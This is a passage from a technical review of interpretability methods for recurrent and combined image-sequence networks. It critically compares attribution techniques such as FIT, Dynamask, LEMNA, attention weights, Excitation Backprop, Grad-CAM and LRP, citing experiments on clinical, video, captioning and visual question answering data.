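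Dynamask and FIT have both been tested on artificial data in which a hidden condition switches between two states, and a different feature determines the label in each state. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the relevant feature at every step as the right answer. On a GRU, Dynamask reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients and 0.70 or less for all other methods, including FIT. Tonekaboni and colleagues had counted only the moments when the condition changed. In their version, FIT scored 0.171 and no other method scored more than 0.041.

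Each method did best when the right answer matched its definition of importance. The methods differ in whether they define an important input as one that supports the current prediction or one that changed it. In both versions, the label depends on a feature at the same step, so neither is a good test of whether a method can find an input the network has stored for many steps.

The results on real patients are also mixed. Both teams used MIMIC-III, a database of records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced each patient's 50 highest-scoring measurements with the preceding values. For a network that predicts death, this lowered the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy, by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.095 with the next best method. For a network that predicts treatments such as ventilation, the drop was 0.050 with FIT and 0.072 with a gradient-based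 estimate of Shapley values. For the first network, they chose patients whose risk had changed sharply, which suits FIT because it scores changes.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the values each method ranked most important with the patient's average over the 48 hours. Dynamask's choices changed the predicted risk most, but they rarely changed the predicted outcome. The replacement also resembles the one Dynamask uses to fit its mask, which gives Dynamask an advantage over the other methods.

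Researchers have since adapted these tools for other hospital data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) describes a version of TimeSHAP that explains every intermediate prediction as well as the last. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses Dynamask with a simple moving average.

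### Neighbouring steps that matter together

A byte of program code means little without the bytes around it. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, wanted to explain an RNN that reads up to 200 bytes of a compiled program, in both directions, and finds where functions begin. Where LIME would fit a single linear model, LEMNA fits a mixture of six to the outputs for 500 randomly masked copies of the input:

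$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \sum_j |\beta_{k,j} - \beta_{k,j-1}| \le S$$

Here π_k is the share of model k in the mixture, β_k contains its byte weights and ε_k is an error term. The mixture can follow a curved boundary between classes that one linear model would miss. The limit S, known as the fused lasso, keeps the weights of neighbouring bytes close, so they tend to enter the explanation together. LEMNA then takes the linear model that fits best near the original input and ranks the bytes by its weights. For a malware classifier with largely independent features, Guo and colleagues raised S from 0.0001 to 10,000, which practically removes the limit.

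On programs compiled at the lowest optimization level, LEMNA reproduced the network's output with an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.178 for LIME. The error was measured only on the explained inputs, so it doesn't establish that the weights are right. Masking is a better test, and when Guo and colleagues masked the five highest-ranked bytes, the RNN kept its original answer in at most 25 per cent of cases.

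They also used the explanations to correct the network. For each error, they made a few copies of the input, replaced the five most misleading bytes with random ones, and retrained the network with the copies added. At one optimization level, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62. The extra copies might have helped regardless of which bytes were replaced, so a comparison with randomly chosen bytes would be needed to show that the explanations contributed.

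In their 2020 survey, Shickel and Rashidi found no demonstration of LIME on sequences, but Guo and colleagues had run it on this RNN two years earlier. The apparent gap therefore arose partly because Shickel and Rashidi missed work in computer security.

TimeSHAP, FIT and LEMNA need only a network's outputs, so they could in principle be used on combined networks. But the sequence models in these studies took tables of events, hospital measurements or bytes as input, and a video contains far more values to mask.

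### Attention weights and RETAIN

An attention layer computes weights as part of the prediction, so reading them requires no extra runs. In a simple classifier, a small trained function gives each hidden state h_t a score s_t, and the layer computes

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where θ contains the output weights. The attention weights α_t are positive and add up to 1, which makes it tempting to read α_t as the importance of input t.

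Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN*, a medical network meant to be interpreted through its attention weights. It has two levels of attention, one for a patient's past visits and one for the variables within each visit, such as diagnoses. They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and reported accuracy comparable to an RNN's. RETAIN processes visits in reverse order so that recent ones are likely to receive more attention, as they would from a doctor. A high weight on a recent visit may therefore partly reflect this ordering.

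RETAIN did poorly in later tests. In Tonekaboni and colleagues' test on predicting death, removing the measurements it ranked highest lowered the area under the ROC curve by only 0.032. But RETAIN's weights explain only its own predictions, so low scores in comparisons with methods that explain a given RNN are weak evidence against it.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in LSTMs that read text in both directions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Across their tasks, the average rank correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

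Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the hidden states alone. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this probability by 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review they found a set that emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and they found very different weights for many other texts. An exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words decide a positive answer and changing their weights did change the output.

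Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights didn't come from a trained network. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, and many sets of weights can produce the same single output for a long review, with an average of 179 words. Other weights might also be a valid explanation without making the first one wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. They trained LSTMs with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news tasks. Shuffling weights that contribute so little does not test attention, so they dropped both news tasks. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. For texts without diabetes,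 the attention weights varied considerably even between these ordinary networks, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for such texts less surprising.

In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. They also trained full LSTMs to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and transferred those weights too. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

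| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights evidently pick out informative words. The alternative weights were much less useful on three tasks but just as useful on anaemia. But the test measures whether the weights are useful for the task, not whether they show how the LSTM reached a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing words, so that part of the case against attention still holds.

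### What a weight on a hidden state refers to

Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations are low because each hidden state may contain information from every word. A weight on h_t therefore applies to that mixture, not to input t. Their best evidence is a comparison with a network that has the same kind of attention layer but processes each word separately. In that network, the correlations between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. On long film reviews the average was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the LSTM.

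Mixing can also explain why shuffling had so little effect. If the LSTM spreads negative sentiment across all the hidden states, so that θ · h_t is about −4.6 at every step, the output is about 0.01 whatever the attention weights are. Input-cell attention avoids this mixing by weighting inputs instead of hidden states.

Recurrence makes attention weights harder to interpret, but so can any layer that mixes information between positions, including the layers of a transformer. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention more faithful, as well as Bastings and Filippova's objection that saliency methods already exist for this purpose. The objection is weaker for LSTMs, where saliency methods have problems of their own. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some researchers now think that whether attention weights explain a model's predictions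 depends heavily on the task.

Recent work on language models also suggests caution in interpreting attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told not to use a particular word. Average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, which doesn't directly show how the model used the information.

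## Experiments on video and captioning networks

In a video or captioning network, the recurrent part receives vectors computed by a CNN, and users cannot interpret a score for a single entry of such a vector. To produce a readable explanation, a method has to continue back into the CNN until it reaches a layer whose values still correspond to positions in the image.

### From the output back to the frames

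Take a network that runs a CNN on each frame, feeds the resulting vector v_t to an LSTM and names the action after the last frame, T. Let A_t be the feature maps of frame t. To reach A_t, the gradient goes back through the product of Jacobians described earlier and then through the CNN:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\; J_T \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial v_t}\; \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial A_t}$$

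Here h is the whole state, including the memory cell. The recurrent factors determine how much credit frame t receives and for which features. The last factor, from the CNN, determines where in the frame the credit goes. An error in the recurrent part can therefore produce a map that highlights a sensible object in the wrong frame.

In a captioning network, the LSTM receives the previous word at every step, so an explanation divides the credit for the eighth word of a caption between the image and the seven words before it.

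### Excitation Backprop for RNNs

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, followed this route with probabilities instead of gradients. They extended a method for CNNs that starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its probability among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$P(a_i \mid a_j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k:\,w_{kj}\ge 0} a_k w_{kj}} \;\text{ if } w_{ij}\ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad P(a_i) = \sum_j P(a_i \mid a_j)\,P(a_j)$$

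Suppose three inputs contribute 1, 3 and −3 to a unit. The first input gets a quarter of the unit's probability, the second gets three quarters, and the third gets none.

The shares are probabilities only if no activation is negative, and the tanh in an LSTM produces negative values. Bargal and colleagues therefore replaced tanh with a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, and reported similar performance. They present the method as one for already trained networks, but someone with an ordinary LSTM would apparently have to train a new one with a rectifier first.

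The paper gives no separate rule for dividing a product between a gate and a signal. In an interview with CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter, Zunino called the extension to LSTMs the trickiest part and said they had solved it by normalizing the probabilities over time:

$$P_N^t(a_i) = \frac{P^t(a_i)}{\sum_{t'}\sum_k P^{t'}(a_k)}$$

Normalization divides every score in the clip by the same number, so it can't determine how to divide a product or brighten an early frame relative to a late one. If each frame receives a fifth of the probability that arrives at its step and the previous state receives the rest, the last frame gets 20 per cent and the frame ten steps earlier gets about 2 per cent, and normalization doesn't change the ratio between them.

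Normalization does matter for the contrastive version of the method, which subtracts one map from another. Bargal and colleagues reverse the signs of the weights in the final classification layer, compute a second normalized map, and subtract it from the first:

$$\mathrm{Map}^t(a_i) = P_N^t(a_i) - \bar P_N^t(a_i)$$

This removes the evidence an action shares with other classes. For surfing, the plain version highlighted the surfer, while the contrastive version highlighted the waves. For a basketball dunk, the plain version highlighted the player and the contrastive version highlighted the hoop.

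The subtraction takes place where the CNN's vectors enter the LSTM. The result then goes back through the CNN to its last block of convolutional layers, producing a map for each frame. To find when the action happens, the method adds up the values in each frame's map, starts a window at the frame with the highest total, and extends it in both directions until it reaches a frame with a negative total.

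Both normalized maps add up to 1, so their difference adds up to 0 over the clip. Unless the two maps' totals match in every frame, the difference will have a negative total in some frames. The method will therefore usually mark only part of a clip as the action, even when the action fills all of it.

### Finding an action in space and time

To test location in space, Bargal and colleagues used about 3,200 videos in which people had drawn boxes around the person performing the action. A map scored a hit if its highest point fell in or very near the box. They compared a CNN that processed each frame separately with a combined network:

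| Method | CNN alone | CNN and LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Contrastive version | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary gradient | 37.3% | 39.2% |

All three methods scored slightly higher on the combined network than on the CNN, although the combined network classified actions no better (83.3 per cent correct, against 83.5). But maps score higher on this test if they highlight people. If the network recognizes a dunk by the hoop, a map that faithfully highlights the hoop would count as a miss.

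To test location in time, they inserted an action into 128-frame clips of a different action. A detected window counted as correct if the frames it shared with the true window made up at least half of all the frames covered by either window. The baseline used the network's probability for the action at each step. The table gives the average precision in per cent.

| Length of action | Length known: probability | Length known: plain | Length known: contrastive | Length unknown: probability | Length unknown: contrastive |
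|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frames | 8.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 41 frames | 28.2 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 47.9 |
| 65 frames | 47.7 | 56.3 | 73.5 | 35.7 | 62.0 |

Longer actions are easier to find by chance. A window of the right length, placed at random, would overlap the action enough to count as correct in about 6, 28 and 56 per cent of clips respectively. Average precision can't exceed the share of clips with a correct window, so with known lengths the contrastive version did better than chance in all three cases.

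The advantage disappeared on real, untrimmed videos. The peak of the contrastive map fell within the action 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for the peak of the network's own probability and 57.3 per cent for a random point. The network's probabilities are therefore enough for someone who only wants to know when the action happened.

These experiments show that the backward pass can carry useful information through an LSTM to individual frames. Bargal and colleagues didn't mask the highlighted frames and run the network again, so the experiments don't show whether those frames determined the label.

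They also applied the method to captioning, but their video captioning network averages the vectors of all frames and gives the LSTM only the average. Each LSTM step corresponds to a word, so the explanation never has to go back through a state that carries information between frames.

### Keeping one frame at a time

Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, avoided the backward pass. Their network samples 26 frames from a video. One LSTM reads the frames and a second writes the caption. To score frame i for word w at position t, they remove every other frame, supply the same preceding words and record the probability q_i that the network now gives to w:

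$$\mathrm{Loss}(t,i,w) = \log\frac{1}{q_i(y_t = w)}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the word still has a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability drops to 0.05. A low loss means high saliency. To score a region, they replace the frame's vector with the CNN's activations at a single grid position. With 64 positions in each of 26 frames, a full set of maps requires 1,690 runs of the LSTMs, though a computer can process them as one batch. Bargal and colleagues need only one backward pass for the plain version and two for the contrastive one.

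Keeping only one frame avoids the problem ordinary masking has when several frames show the same thing, but it misses evidence that depends on movement. No single frame distinguishes a door opening from a door closing, so every frame would score low for "opening" even if the network had used the movement correctly. A one-frame video is also unlike anything the first LSTM processed in training.

The maps suggested a reason for one error. The network described a video of a skier as "a woman is skating on the snow", and the most salient regions for "skating" covered snow and little of the skier. Ramanishka and colleagues stretch every map to the same range, and they warn that this alone can make words such as "a" and "is" seem to have a clear location.

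Their numerical test used photographs, which the network read as a sequence of 64 grid positions, row by row. The highest point of the map fell inside the box for the correct phrase 50.1 per cent of the time. Always choosing the centre of the photograph scored 49.2 per cent, and the contrastive method of Bargal and colleagues later scored 51.2 per cent. The map scored higher than the centre point for animals (69.0 compared with 59.9 per cent) but lower for people (60.1 compared with 64.7 per cent).

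A second measure was the share of the map that fell inside the box. Caption-guided saliency scored 0.473, compared with 0.387 for the attention weights of another captioning network and about 0.32 for a uniform map. These results look stronger, but without a baseline that favours the centre, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from photographers tending to put their subjects there.

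### Grad-CAM on captions and answers

In one captioning example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the Grad-CAM map highlighted a pizza and a man but not a woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention. They also used the same captioning network to compute maps for captions that another network had generated for separate regions of a photograph. These maps highlighted roughly the same regions, although the first network's training had included no information about regions.

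Their question-answering example tests whether the map depends on the answer. The question was about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red base and a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the base, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant. Older gradient methods produced nearly the same map for every answer.

These are selected examples. Only the captioning examples involve going back through an LSTM, because question-answering networks typically combine the image with the question after the LSTM has finished. The captioning maps explain the log probability of a whole caption, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so they don't show which region led to which word.

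### Relevance for images and earlier words

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, adapted LRP to captioning networks with attention, and computed scores for both the image and the earlier words. In one of their networks, the attention layer computes a context vector at each word,

$$c_t = (1-\beta_t)\sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\, I_k + \beta_t\, s_t$$

where I_k is the CNN's vector for region k, α_{t,k} is that region's attention weight, and s_t is a vector that mainly carries information about the text. The value β_t sets how much the network relies on the text.

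LRP starts from the word's score and divides it between the context vector and the LSTM's state. At the attention layer, Sun and colleagues apply the signal-take-all rule, so the attention weights receive no relevance. LRP passes the LSTM's share back to the previous step and divides it again among the image, the previous word and the earlier state. When LRP reaches the first step, Sun and colleagues add up the relevance that each region received at all steps and pass it back through the CNN to the pixels. A map of the attention weights covers only the current step, so it misses image information that entered the state several words earlier.

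Sun and colleagues checked these scores with two deletion tests. In the first, they removed the three most relevant earlier words and measured how far the probability of the explained word fell. Removing the words selected by LRP caused larger and more frequent drops than removing words selected by the gradient methods or at random. In the second, they masked the 20 most relevant 8-by-8-pixel patches of the image and checked whether the network still produced the word. Masking the patches selected by LRP and two other high-resolution methods eliminated the word more often than masking those selected by attention.

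The image test may favour detailed maps. The attention map had a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covered four patches. Its top 20 patches may therefore fill only about five cells, while a detailed map can spread its 20 patches over all the important parts of an object. The word test doesn't have this weakness and is the better evidence that LRP found what the network used, including information that passed through the recurrent part.

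Sun and colleagues then used the maps to look for hallucinated words, which name objects that aren't in the picture. When the network produced "banana" for an image of a yellow frisbee, the frisbee had positive relevance, so the network had misidentified it. In several other cases the image's relevance scores were mostly negative, which suggests that the word came from the preceding text.

The LRP maps were weak at detecting hallucinated words. In a test on 1,742 uses of common object words, 715 of which were wrong, the best statistic from the maps separated correct from hallucinated words with an area under the ROC curve of 0.602, where 0.5 is chance. The network's own value 1 − β_t, which requires no explanation method, scored 0.601.

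They also trained the networks further, using LRP scores to strengthen features with positive relevance and weaken those with negative relevance. Precision on common object words rose in 13 of 16 comparisons with ordinary further training, in the best case from 60.7 to 65.0 per cent. This result is useful but provides little evidence about explaining recurrence, because they passed relevance back only through the final layer and not into the LSTM. They also did not test whether strengthening and weakening features at random might have helped too.

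### Captions that infer gender from context

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used maps to reveal a gender bias in a captioning network and confirmed it with further experiments. The network used its CNN's output to set the initial state of an LSTM. About three quarters of the training images were of men. In the test images, the network described 34 per cent of the women as men and 4 per cent of the men as women.

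Burns and colleagues suspected that the captioning network often inferred gender from the surroundings. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the words "man" and "woman", and masking maps by blanking one square of a 10 by 10 grid at a time. They checked whether the highest point of each map lay on the person. For "man", it did in 34 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps and 40 per cent of the masking maps, compared with 20 and 18 per cent for random points. When the highest point missed the person, it fell on umbrellas, benches and suitcases more often for women than for men, and on trucks, couches and pizza more often for men.

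The masking maps are important here because they don't rely on a gradient through the LSTM. The captions support the same conclusion. In the human captions, 40 per cent of the people pictured with umbrellas were described as women, compared with 64 per cent in the network's captions. A general tendency to write "man" would have produced the opposite error, so something about scenes with umbrellas must have made "woman" more likely.

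The remedy was to train the network on copies of the images with the people masked out and penalize any difference between its probabilities for "man" and "woman" on these copies. A second penalty encouraged the network to choose clearly between the two words when the person was visible, while allowing neutral words such as "person". On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the error rate fell from 19.3 to 8.1 per cent, partly because the network used neutral words more often. The share of masking maps for "man" that pointed to the person rose from 40 to 51 per cent.

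The maps weren't precise enough to prove that any one caption was wrong for the reason shown. Across many images, however, they showed a problem that Burns and colleagues could test and reduce. The recurrent part wasn't an obstacle because the maps only had to show which region of a single image had influenced one word.

### A surveillance network and its hidden layers

Poirier and Lamolle (2024), in *Adapting Visualization Techniques for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, show how much harder a combined network can seem to explain in practice. Their network is designed to detect fights, fires and shootings in surveillance video. It runs VGG19, a convolutional image classifier, on each of 20 frames and feeds the results to a GRU. The data and code are private, so nobody else can repeat the work.

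They found that visualization software for ordinary CNNs didn't work on this network. They then adapted Grad-CAM, but could draw maps only for the output of VGG19, and reported that gradients could not properly reach its inner convolutional layers. One reason they give is that VGG19 uses the same weights for every frame, so the gradient for these weights is a sum over frames.

The sum is real, but Grad-CAM doesn't use it. Let W be the weights of an inner layer and A_t the feature maps it computes for frame t. Then

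$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{20} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_t}\,\frac{\partial A_t}{\partial W}$$

Training uses the left side. Grad-CAM uses a separate gradient ∂y/∂A_t for each frame, and a program must compute all 20 before it can evaluate the sum.

For example, a network could apply one weight w to two frames, so that a_1 = w·x_1, a_2 = w·x_2 and y = 3a_1 + a_2. With inputs x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, the gradient of y with respect to the shared weight is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5, which doesn't show what each frame contributed. The gradients with respect to a_1 and a_2 remain separate, at 3 and 1.

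Poirier and Lamolle also describe a mismatch of dimensions, because VGG19 produces one vector per frame while the GRU expects a sequence. But the 20 vectors, in order, form a sequence, and backpropagation returns one gradient for each. They themselves note that the gradients at VGG19's output correspond one-to-one with the frames.

Their own saliency maps are further evidence against a mathematical obstacle, because they use the gradient at every pixel of every frame, and that gradient has to pass through all the inner layers to reach the pixels. Bargal and colleagues had also drawn maps from a convolutional layer well before the CNN's output, with an ordinary gradient as one of their baselines.

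The obstacle was probably in the software. Poirier and Lamolle built the network with Keras, a programming library, and used its TimeDistributed component to apply VGG19 to each frame. This component encloses the whole CNN and outputs only the final result, so the inner maps are apparently not available to the code that computes the gradients. A programmer could instead split VGG19 at the layer of interest, run the first part on the 20 frames as separate images, store the resulting maps, and run the remaining layers on them. For frames of 112 by 112 pixels, this would allow the use of 14 by 14 maps from the second-to-last block of layers instead of 7 by 7 maps from the last.

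Fading gradients can't explain why only the maps from VGG19's inner layers could not be obtained. Gradients may still fade as they pass back through the GRU to early frames, but that would weaken the maps from the last layer just as much.

This case supports the proposed explanation that visualization software assumed a single feed-forward path. It also suggests that methods for combined networks didn't reach the people who needed them. Bargal and colleagues had released code years earlier, but for a different library, Caffe. Poirier and Lamolle's review of visualization methods doesn't discuss Bargal and colleagues' work or caption-guided saliency. The revised version of their paper, which cites research up to 2025, still describes dedicated methods for combined networks as limited. The adaptations of Grad-CAM to video that it describes are for CNNs whose filters also slide along time.

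### Choosing a network by its maps

Poirier and Lamolle also used their maps to choose between versions of the network. The versions differed in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

| | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.8% | 86.3% |
| Precision | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Recall | 92.8% | 86.3% |
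| F1 score | 87.6% | 87.3% |

The researchers chose the version with dropout. The map for the version without dropout was diffuse and only loosely tied to the person and the weapon. They took this as a sign that the network had overfit, learning details of its training videos that wouldn't help on new ones.

A diffuse map is a good reason to investigate, because a network can score well by recognizing the background of its test videos. But the map isn't evidence that the chosen network will do better on new footage. Overfitting shows up as a drop in accuracy on new data, and the paper reports no such drop for the version without dropout. The preference for maps centred on the person is also based on where people expect the evidence to be, so it is a test of plausibility.

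The case is weaker still because both versions Poirier and Lamolle were choosing between had 1,024 units. At that size, they report, the maps tend to look similar at every level of dropout, so they used a smaller GRU with 64 units to illustrate dropout's effect.

The choice may still have been reasonable, because the F1 scores are almost equal and higher precision means fewer false alarms, which matters in surveillance. Poirier and Lamolle call the episode a modest illustration and don't claim that it validates the approach in general. Masking the person and the weapon, as Burns and colleagues masked people, would have shown whether the more accurate network was relying on the background.

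## Experiments on networks that combine images with language

Unlike a video network, which takes only frames as input, a visual question answering network takes an image and a question. Its answer may depend on the image, the question, or the combination of the two. An explanation that scores pixels and words separately can easily miss the effect of the combination.

### When the answer needs both inputs

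Suppose a network outputs 1 only if feature a is present in the image and feature b is present in the question. Write f(a,b) for the output with both features and put 0 in place of a removed one. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the output. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which one could restore the features, give each feature one half. These add up correctly, but a network that simply added one half for each feature would get the same values. The interaction term tells the two networks apart:

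$$I = f(a,b) - f(a,0) - f(0,b) + f(0,0)$$

The table compares three networks that all output 1 with both features and 0 with neither.

| Network | Output with one feature | Effect of removing either feature | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Adds ½ for each feature | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Needs only one of them | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |

A heat map of Shapley values over the image and another over the question would look the same for all three networks. The effects of removing each feature differ between the networks, and one extra run with both features removed is enough to work out the interaction from them. However, software usually scales each heat map to its own brightest point, which hides the difference. Even unscaled maps don't show which region interacts with which word. With 49 image regions and ten words, there are 490 pairs,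 each with its own interaction term. Samek and colleagues note that heat maps in general cannot show whether features mattered jointly or one by one.

### CLEVR-XAI

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tested heat maps on questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and often partly hide one another. Because a program generates both the scene and the question, researchers can tell which objects the question is about.

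The test set has 10,000 images. Its 39,761 simple questions each ask about one object, for example what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The correct explanation is a mask covering that object's pixels. Another 100,000 complex questions involve comparing, counting or locating objects relative to one another. There is no single right way to decide which objects are relevant to these questions, so Arras and colleagues made several masks. The narrowest covers only objects that the question must single out, such as the grey cube in a question about what lies to its left. The broadest question-based mask covers every object involved in any step of working out the answer.

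The researchers trained a relation network, which has convolutional and recurrent parts. A four-layer CNN reduces the image to a small grid of feature vectors, and an LSTM encodes the question in a final state of 128 numbers. The network combines every pair of grid positions with this state, passes each combination through the same four layers, adds up the results and selects one of 28 answers. It correctly answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones.

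Two scores measure how well a heat map matches a mask. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total relevance that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The single object covers 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03, and a random ranking would have about the same rank accuracy. The table gives average scores for questions the network answered correctly. For complex questions, it uses the narrowest mask and leaves out counting questions.

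| Method | Simple: mass | Simple: rank | Simple: mass on any object | Complex: mass | Complex: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
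| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

LRP did best on both kinds of question. Excitation backprop came second, which is unsurprising because here it is LRP with one particular rule in every layer. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the gradient's variance over such copies.

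Comparing the target with all objects is informative because only the question makes one object more important than another. LRP and integrated gradients both put nearly all their relevance on objects rather than the background, but LRP put about 89 per cent of that relevance on the object in the question, and integrated gradients put about 73 per cent there. LRP's maps therefore reflect how the question changes the way the network uses the image, although a single heat map can't display an interaction.

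Grad-CAM put only about 28 per cent of its object relevance on the target. Arras and colleagues attribute its low scores to averaging, which dilutes the gradient. Averaging probably matters so much here because the CNN computes its feature maps before the network combines them with the question, so a map that responds to metal is equally active wherever there is metal. Only the gradient's variation between positions can distinguish the metal object relevant to the question from other metal objects, and Grad-CAM averages over positions. Grad-CAM's question-answering examples, such as the red and yellow fire hydrant, didn't require it to distinguish between similar objects.

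Resolution also affects Grad-CAM's accuracy. The last convolutional layer's grid is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers more pixels than a typical small object. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, close to the plain gradient's.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The mass scores exaggerate some of the differences. Most methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and Arras and colleagues combined them in whichever way gave the best score. For mass accuracy, this meant squaring the values before adding them. If a map gives 1 to every pixel of an average-sized target and 0.1 to every other pixel, its mass accuracy is about 0.21, but squaring the values raises this to 0.73. Grad-CAM produces only one value per pixel, and its values weren't squared. Squaring doesn't change the ranking of pixels by the size of their values, so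 the rank scores compare Grad-CAM with the other methods more fairly, and it still came last on simple questions.

Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the test itself, without holding back any simple questions. The settings made a large difference. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when its reference image was filled with the average colour, but only 0.27 with a black image, the original recommendation. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with its recommended settings. Someone explaining a network on real photographs has no masks to tune against, so their results will probably be worse.

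The best LRP rule for the image side of a combined network ignores negative contributions, as excitation backprop does. The ε rule works well on LSTMs but did very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it throughout the image side. A combined network may therefore need different rules for its two parts, and software that applies one rule everywhere could make LRP seem unsuitable for such networks.

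The masks also assume that the network doesn't use anything outside the object, such as its shadow. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, which is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, so shadows and surroundings probably had little effect on the scores.

The ranking conflicts with an earlier test in which researchers randomized a network's weights and checked whether its heat maps changed. Grad-CAM passed that test and guided backpropagation failed it. Arras and colleagues argue that the randomization test is too far removed from the actual prediction. But both results can be right, because a method may score well on CLEVR-XAI by highlighting the correct object even if it ignores much of what the later layers do.

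The test also provides little evidence about recurrence. Relevance passes through the relation layers and the CNN to reach the pixels, but never through the LSTM, and Arras and colleagues scored only the image maps. CLEVR-XAI is the best evidence so far that LRP works on the image side of a combined network, but the recurrent side needs a separate test.

### Relevance for the words of the question

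Samek and colleagues applied LRP to both the LSTM and the image part of the same kind of relation network. In the LSTM, they used the signal-take-all rule for products and the ε rule elsewhere. In the image part, they used the rule that ignores negative contributions. They then found the three most relevant words in each of almost 150,000 validation questions and counted which of these words appeared most often for each question type.

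For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, LRP selected "shape" 5,534 times and masking selected it 3,001 times. Gradient × Input most often selected "object", "the" and "thing". For counting questions, LRP often selected "how" and "many", while Gradient × Input again tended to select general words such as "things".

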